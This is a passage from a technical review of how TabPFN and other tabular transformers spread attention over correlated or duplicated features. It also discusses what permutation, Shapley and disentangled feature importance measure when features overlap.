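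An average also counts every head equally, whether or not the prediction depends on that head. In TabPFN-2.5, Gupta and colleagues found one feature-attention head that was two to five times as necessary to the prediction as the others, at the layer where it mattered most. If that head settled on one column and the others did not, the average would understate how much the model relied on that column.

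### When correlated causes crowd out an effect

Correlation can also change which features a model uses. A fall in income may cause a default, while a call from a debt collector is an effect of one. Both predict default in past data, but a model that relies on the calls will fail on new applicants, who have had no such call. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) ask when ordinary training leads a transformer to rely on causes rather than spurious effects.

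Researchers have found that when causal features are strongly correlated with each other, gradient descent filters out the spurious cues and arrives at a predictor that relies almost exclusively on the causes. They call this Correlation Crowding-Out and analyse it in a simplified transformer trained on data from a minimal causal chain. A Dominant-coordinate condition determines when it arises.

Zhang and colleagues describe two coupled processes. In "occupation", the weights aligned with the dominant causal direction grow rapidly while those along other directions stay small. In "crowding-out", the attention logits align with directions that separate the causal branch from its descendants further down the chain, and attention to the descendants falls. They prove convergence guarantees for training dynamics and generalisation, and demonstrate both processes on simulated and real examples,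 including vision and language tasks.

A much simpler linear model offers some intuition for why correlation might help. Suppose ten features all equal the label, nine of them causes and one an effect, and the prediction is a weighted sum whose weights all start at zero. Every weight receives the same gradient, so training ends with each at 0.1. The causes together supply 90% of the prediction and the effect 10%. With one cause and one effect, each would supply half. The nine causes jointly reduce the error nine times as fast as the effect does, so the error is gone before the effect's weight has grown much.

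This toy model leaves out attention and doesn't reproduce the near-total reliance on causes that Zhang and colleagues derive. It also has no way to distinguish causes from effects, so nine correlated effects would crowd out a single cause just as well. Their result concerns strong correlation among the causes, but real tables often contain groups of correlated effects too, which suggests some caution about using correlation to make a model rely on causes.

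Language models do not always prefer causes. In *CAT* (2025), which proposes a method for steering attention with causal knowledge, a model trained in the ordinary way on data generated from a causal graph attended to spurious factors such as clothing size and failed on data unlike its training data. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, since they claim only that ordinary training can be enough under suitable conditions.

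### Why TabPFN might behave differently

Zhang and colleagues find that strong correlation narrows what a model relies on, while Hu and Ghelichi find that TabPFN spreads attention when correlated features are added to the table. These results can be reconciled because the first concerns competition between causes and effects, and the second concerns competition between informative features and transformations of them. A model could ignore every effect and still divide its attention evenly among the causes. Similarly, the nine causes in the toy model displace most of the effect's contribution and end up with equal weights.

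The studies also measure different quantities. Zhang and colleagues describe what the trained predictor relies on, whereas Hu and Ghelichi describe spreading in the attention weights, which may not reflect what the model relies on.

TabPFN might not crowd out effects even if a table contained them, for several reasons that are all conjecture. The most obvious is that its parameters are already fixed when it receives a table. In Correlation Crowding-Out, gradient descent acts on the competing features, and the early growth of one set of weights holds back another. TabPFN's weights cannot grow in this way. However, Hu and Ghelichi mention research suggesting that transformers may carry out something like gradient descent inside a forward pass when they learn from examples in their input. If TabPFN does this, a form of crowding-out could happen without any change to its parameters.

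TabPFN's pre-training data are a stronger reason to doubt this. The label in each synthetic table is a node of a causal graph, so in many tables some columns should be effects of the label. Those columns are legitimate predictors because the rows with hidden labels come from the same graph as the labelled rows. A network that ignored effects would predict the hidden labels in such tables less accurately. Pre-training therefore favours using whichever columns are informative in a given table, and an effect is often more informative than a cause.

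Architecture could also matter. Zhang and colleagues prove their result for a simplified transformer, whereas attention in TabPFN could settle on one feature in one layer and spread over several in the next.

Hu and Ghelichi speculate that TabPFN favors useful features because pre-training on causal models trained it to pick out consistently predictive relations. They suggest that a decisive test would probably need comparable models pre-trained on different kinds of synthetic data. An experiment that takes less compute would address the training conjecture by training a small FT-Transformer on the same tables they gave TabPFN and comparing the two models head by head. If FT-Transformer settled on single columns where TabPFN spread its attention, training on the table would become a more likely explanation, although the two architectures differ in other ways.

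### "Explaining away" and doubly normalised attention

An older line of work treats concentrated attention as a fault. In *Attention that does not Explain Away*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020) argued that softmax can filter out some inputs completely. They borrowed the term "explaining away" from probability theory, where learning that it rained makes it less likely that a sprinkler wet the grass. In their view, a few well-attended tokens similarly account for the layer's entire output, and the information in the others is lost.

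Softmax makes each query's weights sum to one, but it doesn't require any particular token to receive weight from any query. Ding and colleagues count a token as explained away if its total attention, summed over all the queries, is below $10^{-8}$. Their remedy normalises twice. For query $i$ and token $j$ with logit $s_{ij}$, the weights are

$$\xi_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{s_{i'j}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\xi_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} \xi_{ij'}}$$

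The first step scales each token's weights to sum to one across the queries. The second scales each query's weights to sum to one across the tokens, as in softmax. With $S$ tokens, a query's weights total at most $S$ after the first step, so the second step divides them by at most $S$. Every token therefore keeps a total attention of at least $1/S$.

Ding and colleagues first tested this on questions about images. Three object detectors each described 100 regions of a picture, and a single attention head combined their descriptions. With softmax, most of the inputs to that head fell below the threshold. Double normalisation raised accuracy from 69.14% to 69.70% on one test set and from 69.50% to 70.01% on another. They attribute the gain to the information that double normalisation preserves. Since the three detectors describe the same picture, some of the gain may also come from averaging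 their errors, though the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In a BERT-type language model, double normalisation raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 84.5 to 85.2. A hybrid that learned how to mix softmax and double normalisation gave double normalisation the larger share in all 24 layers. In headline writing, where discarding information should help, the hybrid relied more on softmax in the encoder, but double normalisation alone still scored slightly higher than softmax alone.

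Explaining away differs from division among copies in how much attention a token gets and in what information the network loses. In the example with eight copies of A, each A token received 9.7% of one query's attention. The group's 87.4% of that attention would have to be divided evenly among more than 87 million tokens before each token's share fell below $10^{-8}$. Division among copies loses no information, because the group still passes on what its members share. Explaining away can lose information, because the token that softmax explains away may hold something that no other token does.

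The two can coincide when a head attends so heavily to one copy that the others receive almost no attention from any query. Those other copies then meet Ding and colleagues' definition, but losing them does no harm if they are exact copies.

Copies with identical keys also divide attention equally under double normalisation, because both steps treat them alike. The guaranteed minimum applies to each token separately, so nine copies of income would get nine guaranteed shares and loan amount would get one.

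## What happened when correlated features were added to TabPFN's input

Hu and Ghelichi tested TabPFN on tables with added random columns and on tables with added transformed copies of the informative columns. Accuracy held in both tests, but the ranking of features by attention held only with the random columns.

### The baseline

They generated their data with a function from Python's scikit-learn library. It draws the two informative features from one bell-shaped cluster per class, and at the setting they used, it assigns 1% of the labels at random. The baseline table had 1,500 training rows, two informative features and six random ones. They used version 2 of TabPFN with one token per column, ran a single forward pass instead of averaging several, and switched off the usual shuffling of columns, so each position in an attention map corresponds to a known column.

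TabPFN reached a ROC-AUC of 0.974 on the test rows. In maps averaged over rows and heads, attention in layer 3 went mostly to the label token. In layers 6 and 9 it spread across the features and then began to concentrate, and in layer 12 the two informative features received most of it. In two-dimensional projections of the tokens, informative and random features were mixed in layer 3 and separable by a straight line in layer 12. SHAP values were large for the two informative features and negligible for the rest. The first informative feature received more attention and had larger SHAP values than the second.

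### The attention metrics

The metrics treat the attention that features receive as a distribution. Three of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a reference $q$ and is zero when the two are the same:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The last column of the table shows the metrics for the earlier example, in which A and B each get 43.5% of the attention and six random features get 2.2% each.

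| Metric | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Informative proportion | Share of attention on the two informative features | 0.87 |
| Attention ratio | Mean attention on the informative features, divided by mean attention on all other features | 20.1 |
| Mean rank | Average position of the informative features, counting from 0 | 0.5 |
| Top-2 proportion | Share of the informative features that are among the two most attended | 1 |
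| KL1 | Divergence from equal attention on every feature | 0.86 |
| KL2 | Divergence from a reference with equal weights on the informative features and $10^{-6}$ on each other feature | 1.18 |
| KL3 | As KL2, but the informative and correlated features all share the large weights equally | – |

A high KL1 means that attention is concentrated, and a low KL2 means that nearly all of the attention is divided evenly between the two informative features. KL1 also depends on the number of features. If two of $n$ features share all the attention equally, KL1 is $\log(n/2)$, which is 0.69 for 4 features and 5.5 for 512.

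### Adding random features

In the first test, Hu and Ghelichi added random features to widen the table from 4 to 512 columns. ROC-AUC stayed high, and both informative features ranked in the top two throughout. KL1 stayed above 0.2, but that is weak evidence of concentration in a wide table, so the ranking is more convincing.

KL2 rose as the table widened. The paper offers two explanations: TabPFN may favour one informative feature over the other, and some random features may receive more attention than the tiny weight they have in the reference. The first can account for very little, because KL2 would be only $\log 2$, or 0.69, even if one informative feature took all the attention. Anything above that has to come from attention on the random features.

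They repeated the tests on three other versions of the data: one with a different random seed, one with two clusters per class, and one with the classes closer together. At 512 columns, an informative feature received between 126 and 168 times as much attention in layer 12 as the average random feature. But there were 510 random features, so together they must have held 60% to 67% of the attention that went to features.

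If the fixed budget were the only factor, this ratio would have stayed the same as the table widened. With the different seed, it rose from 48 at 8 columns to 264 at 128 columns, then fell to 168 at 512. The other two versions followed the same pattern. TabPFN therefore seems to separate informative from random columns more sharply in moderately wide tables than in narrow ones. This check is inexact, however, because it uses averages over rows and heads.

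### Adding correlated features

In the second test, the table always had 512 columns, so the number of tokens competing for attention never changed. Two columns were informative, between 1 and 128 were correlated features, and the rest were random. Each correlated feature was the square, the sine or the exponential of an informative feature, or the product of the two informative features. Before taking the exponential, the researchers cut off values below −3 and above 3. They then rescaled and shifted each correlated feature by random amounts so that no two were the same.

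ROC-AUC again did not drop, but the informative features' share of attention fell at first, and occasionally one of them left the top two. The table compares the two tests on the three alternative versions of the data. Each cell gives the values at the start and end of the test.

| Version of the data | ROC-AUC, 8 to 512 columns | Attention ratio, 8 to 512 columns | ROC-AUC, 2 to 128 correlated features | Attention ratio, 2 to 128 correlated features |
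|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 0.995 to 0.997 | 48 to 168 | 0.997 to 0.997 | 81 to 6 |
| Two clusters per class | 0.986 to 0.984 | 62 to 126 | 0.985 to 0.984 | 73 to 21 |
| Classes closer together | 0.888 to 0.875 | 66 to 142 | 0.875 to 0.873 | 151 to 11 |

The last row matters most for the claim about accuracy. A ROC-AUC of 0.997 is so close to the maximum that a small loss of performance might not show, but the score of 0.875 had plenty of room to rise or fall and still barely changed.

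The ratio can fall even if informative features keep their full advantage over random ones, because its denominator combines correlated and random columns. It drops whenever a column that attracts attention replaces one that doesn't. If informative features kept the advantage they had at 512 columns in the random-feature test, the ratios at 128 correlated features imply that an average correlated feature received 63%, 16% and 34% as much attention as an average informative one in the three versions, compared with less than 1% for a random feature.

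Under the same assumption, the two informative features' share of attention in the first version fell from 40% to 2%, while the combined share of the informative and correlated features reached 97%. The worked example with eight copies of A shows the same pattern.

TabPFN did not treat the 130 related columns as interchangeable, however. The two informative features usually ranked in the top two places, which would happen only once in 8,385 draws if the order were random. Either the trained network favors the original features or most of the transforms are worse predictors.

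Correlated features disrupted the SHAP ranking in a similar way. With eight of them in the table, the first informative feature still ranked first, but the second fell out of the top two, and the correlated features had higher SHAP values than the random ones. SHAP values are calculated from changes in the model's output when its inputs change, so this is evidence that TabPFN's predictions use the correlated columns, which attention weights alone could not establish. This evidence comes from a single table.

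Hu and Ghelichi also increased the training rows to 12,000 and, separately, flipped up to 35% of the labels. The informative features still ranked highest in both tests; only adding correlated features disrupted that ranking.

### What the KL comparisons establish

Hu and Ghelichi report that KL3 was smaller than both KL1 and KL2 when there were many correlated features, and conclude that correlated features compete with the informative ones for attention. The comparison with KL2 can't support this conclusion by itself. If TabPFN spread its attention evenly over all 512 columns, whatever they contained, then with 128 correlated features KL2 would be about 7.5 and KL3 about 5.3. KL3 would be smaller only because its reference puts large weights on more columns.

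The comparison with KL1 is more demanding, since perfectly even attention gives a KL1 of zero. Write $G$ for the share of attention on the 130 informative and correlated features together, and $I$ for the share on the two informative ones. With attention measured over the 512 features, the definitions give

$$\text{KL1} - \text{KL3} \approx 8.95\,G - 7.58, \qquad \text{KL2} - \text{KL3} \approx 8.95\,G - 13.12\,I$$

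KL3 is therefore below KL1 exactly when the 130 features receive more than about 85% of the attention. This inequality doesn't show how the attention is divided among them, since it would also hold if the two informative features received all of it. KL3 is below KL2 when the informative features receive less than about 68% of the attention that goes to the 130.

If both inequalities hold at 128 correlated features, the correlated features must get at least 27% of all attention, and on average each must get at least five times as much as a random feature. So the two comparisons together, but neither alone, support the conclusion that correlated features draw attention away from the informative ones.

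### Which weights can affect the prediction

The attention ratios in the table come from layer 12, the last layer, and the heatmaps count the attention that a feature receives from every token in the row. Most of those weights do not affect the output. TabPFN computes its prediction from the label column's token. After layer 12's attention across features, information moves only between rows in the same column, so what a feature's token gains in that step cannot affect the label's token. With 512 features, this applies to 512 of the 513 queries.

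Training also never adjusted these attention patterns directly, because they had no effect on the loss. The label's attention in layer 12 may well be just as concentrated on the informative features, but we can't confirm this from a figure that pools all the queries. Kolberg and colleagues avoid this problem in TabPFN-Wide by using only the label's query.

Results from TabPFN-2.5 suggest that earlier layers are more worth examining than the last. Gupta and colleagues corrupted one column of a small table, then restored parts of the computation from a clean run. In the first five of 18 layers, restoring the attention output at the corrupted column's token was enough to recover the prediction. By the last layer, this no longer worked, but restoring the attention output at the label's token did.

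Gupta and colleagues point out that averaging attention maps before measuring their spread overstates it. KL1 is $\log n$ minus the attention's entropy, which is a standard measure of spread, so a KL1 computed from an averaged map understates how concentrated individual heads are.

The average also gives every head equal weight, although some heads matter more than others. In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) scored each of the 48 heads in TransTab, another tabular transformer, by how strongly its output affected the loss. They then removed heads in different orders on 40 datasets. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first did the least damage in 116 of 160 comparisons. The important heads were scattered across layers and differed between datasets, so an analyst can't fix the problem by always looking at the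 same few heads.

### Is a transform a wrong answer?

The ranking metrics count it as a failure when a correlated feature outranks an informative one. This is harsh for some of the transforms, such as the exponential. Because $e^x$ always rises with $x$, it determines $x$ exactly between −3 and 3. A table whose labels come from $x$ is identical to one whose labels come from the logarithm of $e^x$, so no model could identify from the data which column the generator used.

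The other transforms usually lose information. The square loses the sign, and the sine gives 1 and 2.14 nearly the same value. The product of the two informative features can be a poor predictor or a very good one. If one class centres on (1, 1) and the other on (1, −1), the product centres on 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so a high rank for it may be correct.

Hu and Ghelichi do not report which original feature the added column in second place was derived from, which also affects how much information an analyst loses by keeping only the top two columns. The loss may be small if the column is a transform of the second informative feature, but if it is a transform of the first, both columns contain the same information and the second feature's information is lost.

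Copies of this kind are normal because TabPFN makes its own. Gupta and colleagues explain that the default preprocessing in the regression version of TabPFN-2.5 keeps each column and adds a rescaled version based on the order of its values. A table with three features becomes one with seven: the three original columns, three rescaled versions, and one column that serves as a fingerprint. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 adds combinations of existing columns in some of the passes it averages. An attention map from a default run therefore shows attention already divided among versions of the same column, before the analyst has added any.

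It is unclear how far the result generalizes beyond these tests. Hu and Ghelichi used only one checkpoint and synthetic data, and they could not test tables that were both very wide and very long because storing the full attention matrices took too much memory. They call for tests on real data.

### Ranking genes by attention

Kolberg and colleagues are more confident that attention scores measure importance, and their main test supports them within its limits. They generated tables with 50 rows and between 200 and 5,000 features, of which 3, 5 or 7 were informative. If a table had 5 informative features, for example, they checked how many of those were among the 5 features that received the most attention from the label. TabPFN-Wide's attention scores recovered the informative features about as well as the importance scores of a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

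All the other features in these tables were random, so the result agrees with the random-feature test on version 2. It doesn't settle the harder case of redundant or repeated columns, which these tables did not include.

This is a little surprising given how they trained the model. To adapt TabPFN to wide data, they continued its pre-training on tables widened with thousands of correlated columns. Most of the new numerical columns were sparse mixtures of the original columns plus noise, and they left the originals out of about half the tables. The network had to predict from noisy, overlapping measurements, which should encourage it to spread attention over them. Adding such columns to the recovery test would show whether attention still identifies the informative features or only the groups they belong to.

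On real data, they looked up the ten highest-ranked genes for each cancer in the medical literature. For ovarian cancer, six genes had a direct link to the disease and two had a link to cancer in general. The counts were three and seven for sarcoma, and one and five for low-grade glioma, a brain tumour. They suggest that sarcoma and glioma may have fewer direct links because they have been studied less, but do not rule out variability in the attention scores. Counts for ten randomly chosen genes would make these results easier to interpret, since many genes have some published connection to cancer.

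A literature search also can't detect the error that correlation causes. Two of the top genes for breast cancer are ESR1, which encodes an oestrogen receptor, and GATA3. For GATA3, Kolberg and colleagues cite a paper that describes a feedback loop between the two. If the genes' activity rises and falls together, the model could divide attention between them in many ways, and whichever ranked first would pass the literature check. Kolberg and colleagues advise caution in applying the method to realistic biomedical data and leave a systematic evaluation to future work.

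### What interventions on TabPFN show

To test whether an attention pattern matters, researchers can intervene on part of the network's computation and measure the effect on the prediction. Gupta and colleagues removed the heads that attend across features in TabPFN-2.5, one at a time. They used two synthetic regression tasks, whose targets were $a \cdot b + c$ and the square of the sum of 50 features.

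In the first layer, two of the three heads had almost equally concentrated attention, with scores of 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale where 0 means a single token gets all the attention. In the first task, removing one of them shifted predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head, while removing the other had almost no effect. A head can therefore focus on a few columns while having little effect on the prediction.

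The same experiments show that a feature can be important even when an intervention at one point in the network has little effect. Removing the attention output at the token holding $c$ changed the prediction by 1%, although $c$ is a full term in the target. The removal affected what that token receives from other columns but left its own content in place, and an additive term like $c$ needs little information from other columns.

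Biloš and colleagues found a much larger effect in the other kind of attention, between rows. In version 2 of TabPFN, rows with unknown labels attend most sharply to a few labelled rows in layer 9. A vote using those rows' labels, weighted by attention, had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities across 49 datasets. Replacing this attention pattern with a uniform one reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class.

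So attention between rows in that layer is essential to the prediction, and its weights come close to describing how the model reaches it. They show which borrowers influenced a decision about an applicant, but not whether income or salary deposits did, because the weights for those columns are in the attention across features. Neither study changed how the model divides attention among correlated columns.

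### Duplicated columns and duplicated rows

McCarter's experiment comes closest to copying a column exactly. Repeating the only feature pushed TabPFN's probabilities away from 0.5. The experiment used version 1, which has no attention across features to divide among the copies, so the effect must come from how the network combines a row's values into a single token.

The finding that accuracy holds still calls for caution, because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If duplicated columns moved predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.9, ROC-AUC would stay the same even though the model had become more confident for no good reason. Correlated features could have had this effect in version 2 without changing the reported ROC-AUC. A measure that penalises misplaced confidence, such as log loss, would show whether they did.

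Duplicating rows had a different effect. When McCarter copied both labelled rows the same number of times, the predictions did not visibly change, as one would expect from softmax when every token repeats equally often. Copying only one row oddly made the model more confident in that row's class on that row's side and in the other class on the other side.

*Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (2026) reports a larger test of copying rows unequally, using 15 datasets and starting from 128 labelled rows. On 13 of the datasets, ROC-AUC changed by at most about 0.015, even when up to 70% of the rows were duplicates. On a dataset of blood donors, where the signal is weak, it fell from 0.686 to 0.583. These results concern attention between rows, so they don't show what happens when an analyst adds a correlated feature, such as a second income column.

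### Could random column vectors break ties?

TabPFN's random column vectors keep the tokens of exact copies from being identical. Ye and colleagues give the token for column $j$ as

$$x_j\,(u + r_j), \qquad r_j = W p_j$$

where $x_j$ is the value in the cell, $u$ is the shared vector, $p_j$ is random and $W$ is a matrix that the network learned in pre-training. For two copies with the same value $x$, the tokens differ by $x(r_1 - r_2)$. In the first layer, the difference between their logits is then proportional to $x$. If values are centred on zero, the copy that gets more attention for borrowers with above-average income gets less for those with below-average income, and in an average over rows the two leads partly cancel. If the random vector instead enters as a separate term, without the multiplication by $x$, the same copy leads in every row.

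The vectors can therefore break ties. When Ye and colleagues replaced FT-Transformer's learned column vectors with random ones and retrained it on 45 datasets, its average rank among the compared methods got only slightly worse.

Biloš and colleagues set $W$ to zero in the released version 2, which removes the differences between columns, and accuracy on their benchmark did not change. Before such edits, reordering the columns could change a model's accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on some datasets. This sensitivity conflicts with Hu and Ghelichi's statement that TabPFN's design prevents column order from affecting its predictions.

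The same edit would directly test how the random vectors affect attention. With $W$ at zero and one column per token, exact copies of a column have identical tokens in every layer and must receive identical attention, so any difference after $W$ is restored comes from the random vectors. In the correlated-feature experiment, the columns also differ in their values, so the random vectors can't be the whole reason that one gets more attention than another. Running the same table several times with new random vectors would show how often the column ranked second changes by chance.

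## What "importance" means when features overlap

Hu and Ghelichi counted it against TabPFN when a transform of an informative feature received more attention than the original. That makes sense if "important" means "used to generate the label". But an analyst might want to know which columns predict the label well, or which ones the model uses. These three meanings give the same ranking when the features are independent and the model is simple and additive, but they can give quite different rankings when features are correlated.

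### One example, several answers

Suppose a target equals $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this formula. Compared with always predicting the average, using $x_1$ alone lowers the mean squared error by 0.49, and using $x_2$ alone lowers it by 0.09. Deleting either feature and refitting the model raises the error by the same amounts. Shuffling a feature's values raises the error by twice as much, 0.98 for $x_1$ and 0.18 for $x_2$, so the ratio between the two increases is the same.

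Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, point out that such measures agree only in very special cases, such as additive models with independent features. An interaction between features is enough to make them differ. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it.

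Correlation makes the importance measures disagree even without an interaction. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the target is now $x_1$. The same model, $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, still predicts the target perfectly.

| Kind of importance | How to compute it | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | Fall in squared error from using this feature alone | 1 | 1 |
| Removal | Rise in squared error after deleting the feature and refitting | 0 | 0 |
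| Permutation | Rise in squared error after shuffling the column, with the model fixed | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Shapley, correlation broken | Share of each prediction | 70% | 30% |
| Shapley, correlation respected | Share of each prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Causal | Effect on the target of changing the feature in the world | Unknown | Unknown |

Each feature alone predicts the target perfectly, so single-feature importance is 1 for both. Removing either one and refitting the model does not make its predictions worse, because the model can use the other.

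Permutation importance keeps the model fixed. If shuffling replaces $x_1$ with another row's value $x_1'$, the prediction changes by $0.7(x_1' - x_1)$. The difference between two independent values with variance 1 has variance 2, so the squared error rises by 0.49 × 2 = 0.98. For $x_2$ it rises by 0.09 × 2 = 0.18. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that for linear models fitted by least squares, the increase per row is $2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. This increase doesn't depend on how the features correlate.

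A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features one at a time. The value depends on how the analyst fills in the features that are still hidden. The interventional version draws them from their overall distribution, which breaks any correlation with the revealed features. The observational version draws them from rows that match the revealed values.

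For a borrower whose two features both equal $x$, revealing $x_1$ in the interventional version adds $0.7x$ to the expected prediction, whether it comes first (from 0 to $0.7x$) or second (from $0.3x$ to $x$). In the observational version, whichever feature comes first moves the expected prediction from 0 to $x$, because it also determines the other feature. The second adds nothing, so each feature gets $x/2$ when averaged over the two orders.

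None of these numbers is a causal effect. The same data could arise if $x_1$ caused the target and $x_2$ merely recorded $x_1$, if the roles were reversed, or if something else caused all three. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if someone assigns a feature's values at random and records the outcomes those values produce, the feature has a causal effect exactly when it is associated with the outcome. But randomly assigning $x_1$ alone would produce rows in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and the data contain no such rows.

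Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each importance measure to a type of decision. A lender needs single-feature importance to judge whether a cheap measurement could replace the full set of columns, and removal importance to decide whether to pay for one more column. They prefer Shapley importance when several correlated measurements record the same underlying thing and someone has to divide the credit among them.

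### Describing the model or describing the data

Researchers have argued for years about which version of Shapley values is right. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that it depends on whether an analyst wants to describe a particular fitted model or use the model to learn about the data. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what a particular model computes, but a faithful explanation can still be a poor guide to how well a column predicts in general.

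Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the best case for describing the model. Suppose the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The observational version still gives $x_2$ half the credit, while the interventional version gives it zero. Zero is the only sensible answer if the aim is to find out which inputs change the output. The two versions can also differ widely when the features are not exact copies. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) includes a simulated linear model in which an unused feature has an importance of 1.28 when the method accounts for correlation and exactly 0 when it does not.

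A high interventional SHAP value implies that the model uses the column, but a high observational value does not. The SHAP evidence that TabPFN uses correlated columns therefore holds only if the values are interventional.

Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Then they replaced up to ten features, in rank order, with their average values and recorded how the predicted risk changed. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

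However, the test strongly favours that ranking because, in a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average. This is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. A rejected applicant also can't edit a single value in the lender's data. If she finds a better-paid job, her income and her salary deposits will rise together, so the interventional values may not reflect the effect of a real change.

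The best argument for explanations that describe the data comes from biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the others. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments doesn't care which of two similar genes the Lasso happened to keep, and a method that gives dropped genes no credit could miss the one that affects the drug response.

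They found that a different model could achieve much the same result. Elastic net, a related method that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, recovered more of the true genes with interventional values than the Lasso did. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. So an analyst who wants to spread credit can do so through the choice of model or attribution method.

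Describing the data can also help a lender find hidden dependence on a protected attribute, such as ethnicity. If the lender deletes the attribute but keeps columns that correlate with it, the attribute's interventional value is zero because the model never receives it, but its observational value can be well above zero. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted death within five years from four features. Body mass index was not one of them, but when they added it to the explanation, it received credit through its correlation with the four. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, also list hidden dependence on sensitive attributes among the drawbacks of ignoring correlation.

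### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to breaking correlations is that it requires predictions for impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch's example is a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men, and the importance score depends partly on what the model predicts for them.

The objection applies fully to the two copies. In every row that can occur, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same value $x$, so the model returns $0.7x + 0.3x = x$. Swapping the coefficients would leave the predictions on these rows unchanged, but it would change the permutation scores from 0.98 and 0.18 to 0.18 and 0.98. The difference between the two scores therefore comes entirely from rows that never occur.

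More flexible models can make erratic predictions for such rows. Hooker and Mentch simulated a linear target with ten features and gave two of them a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient 20% larger. This did not happen when the features were independent, and linear models kept the right order in both cases. To find out why, they trained forests on a target that depended only on $x_1$, with a correlated feature $x_2$ as another input. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. Further away, where most of the shuffled rows fell, they also varied with $x_2$.

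Janzing and colleagues reply by distinguishing features in the world from inputs to an algorithm. A borrower's real income and deposits are correlated, but a programmer can enter any two numbers and the algorithm will return a prediction. The inputs cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect each other. On this view, if a forest's prediction changes when someone changes only $x_2$, the forest depends on $x_2$, and permutation importance correctly reflects that dependence.

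The reply succeeds for questions about the model. Hooker and Mentch compared the scores with the function that generated the data, so their results show that permutation importance can mislead people about how the data were generated, but not that it is wrong about the forest. A lender might also have good reason to care about mismatched inputs, for example if a payroll error or a fraudulent application could produce them.

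But a true statement about impossible rows may be of little use to someone who wants to know how the model treats real borrowers, and explanations that depend on such rows can be manipulated. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely only on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for all realistic inputs. Researchers reduced that feature's interventional Shapley value to zero by changing only how the models behave on unrealistic inputs.

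Hooker and Mentch recommend removing a feature and refitting, or shuffling it only in ways that preserve its relation to the other features. They prove that for linear models these methods give scores proportional to $\beta_j^2$ times the variance of the part of $x_j$ that the other features can't predict. For exact copies that part is zero, so both copies score zero. Preserving correlations also requires estimating how each feature depends on the others, which is difficult when features are nearly identical. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 95% confidence intervals for two correlated features contained the true value only 77% and 70% of the time.

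### Disentangled Feature Importance

Two columns can both receive zero importance even though each predicts the target perfectly. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) accept zero as the right answer for someone choosing which columns to keep, but argue that it is wrong for someone who wants to know which columns carry the predictive signal. If several correlated columns carry that signal, each may deserve credit.

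Their method, DFI, has three steps. It first converts the features $X$ into the same number of independent variables $Z$, by a technique called optimal transport that moves the data as little as possible. It then measures how much the expected target varies when one $Z_j$ changes and the others stay fixed. Finally, it passes that importance back to each original feature according to how strongly the feature moves with $Z_j$:

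$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_j \mathbb{E}\!\left[\text{Var}\big(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}\big)\left(\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\eta(Z)$ is the expected target given $Z$, $Z_{-j}$ is all the independent variables except $Z_j$, and $S_l(z)$ is the expected value of feature $l$ when $Z = z$. Because the $Z_j$ are independent, changing one of them alone doesn't create an impossible combination.

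One of their simulations used the target $5X_1$ plus noise, with a second feature $X_2$ that had a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. For normally distributed features, the DFI scores can be calculated by simple arithmetic. The independent variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have importances of 20 and 5. $X_1$ receives 80% of the importance of $Z_1$ and 20% of that of $Z_2$, which makes 17, and $X_2$ receives the remaining 8. These scores add up to 25, the full variance that the features explain. Removal importance would be 9 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, which leaves out the 16 that the features share.

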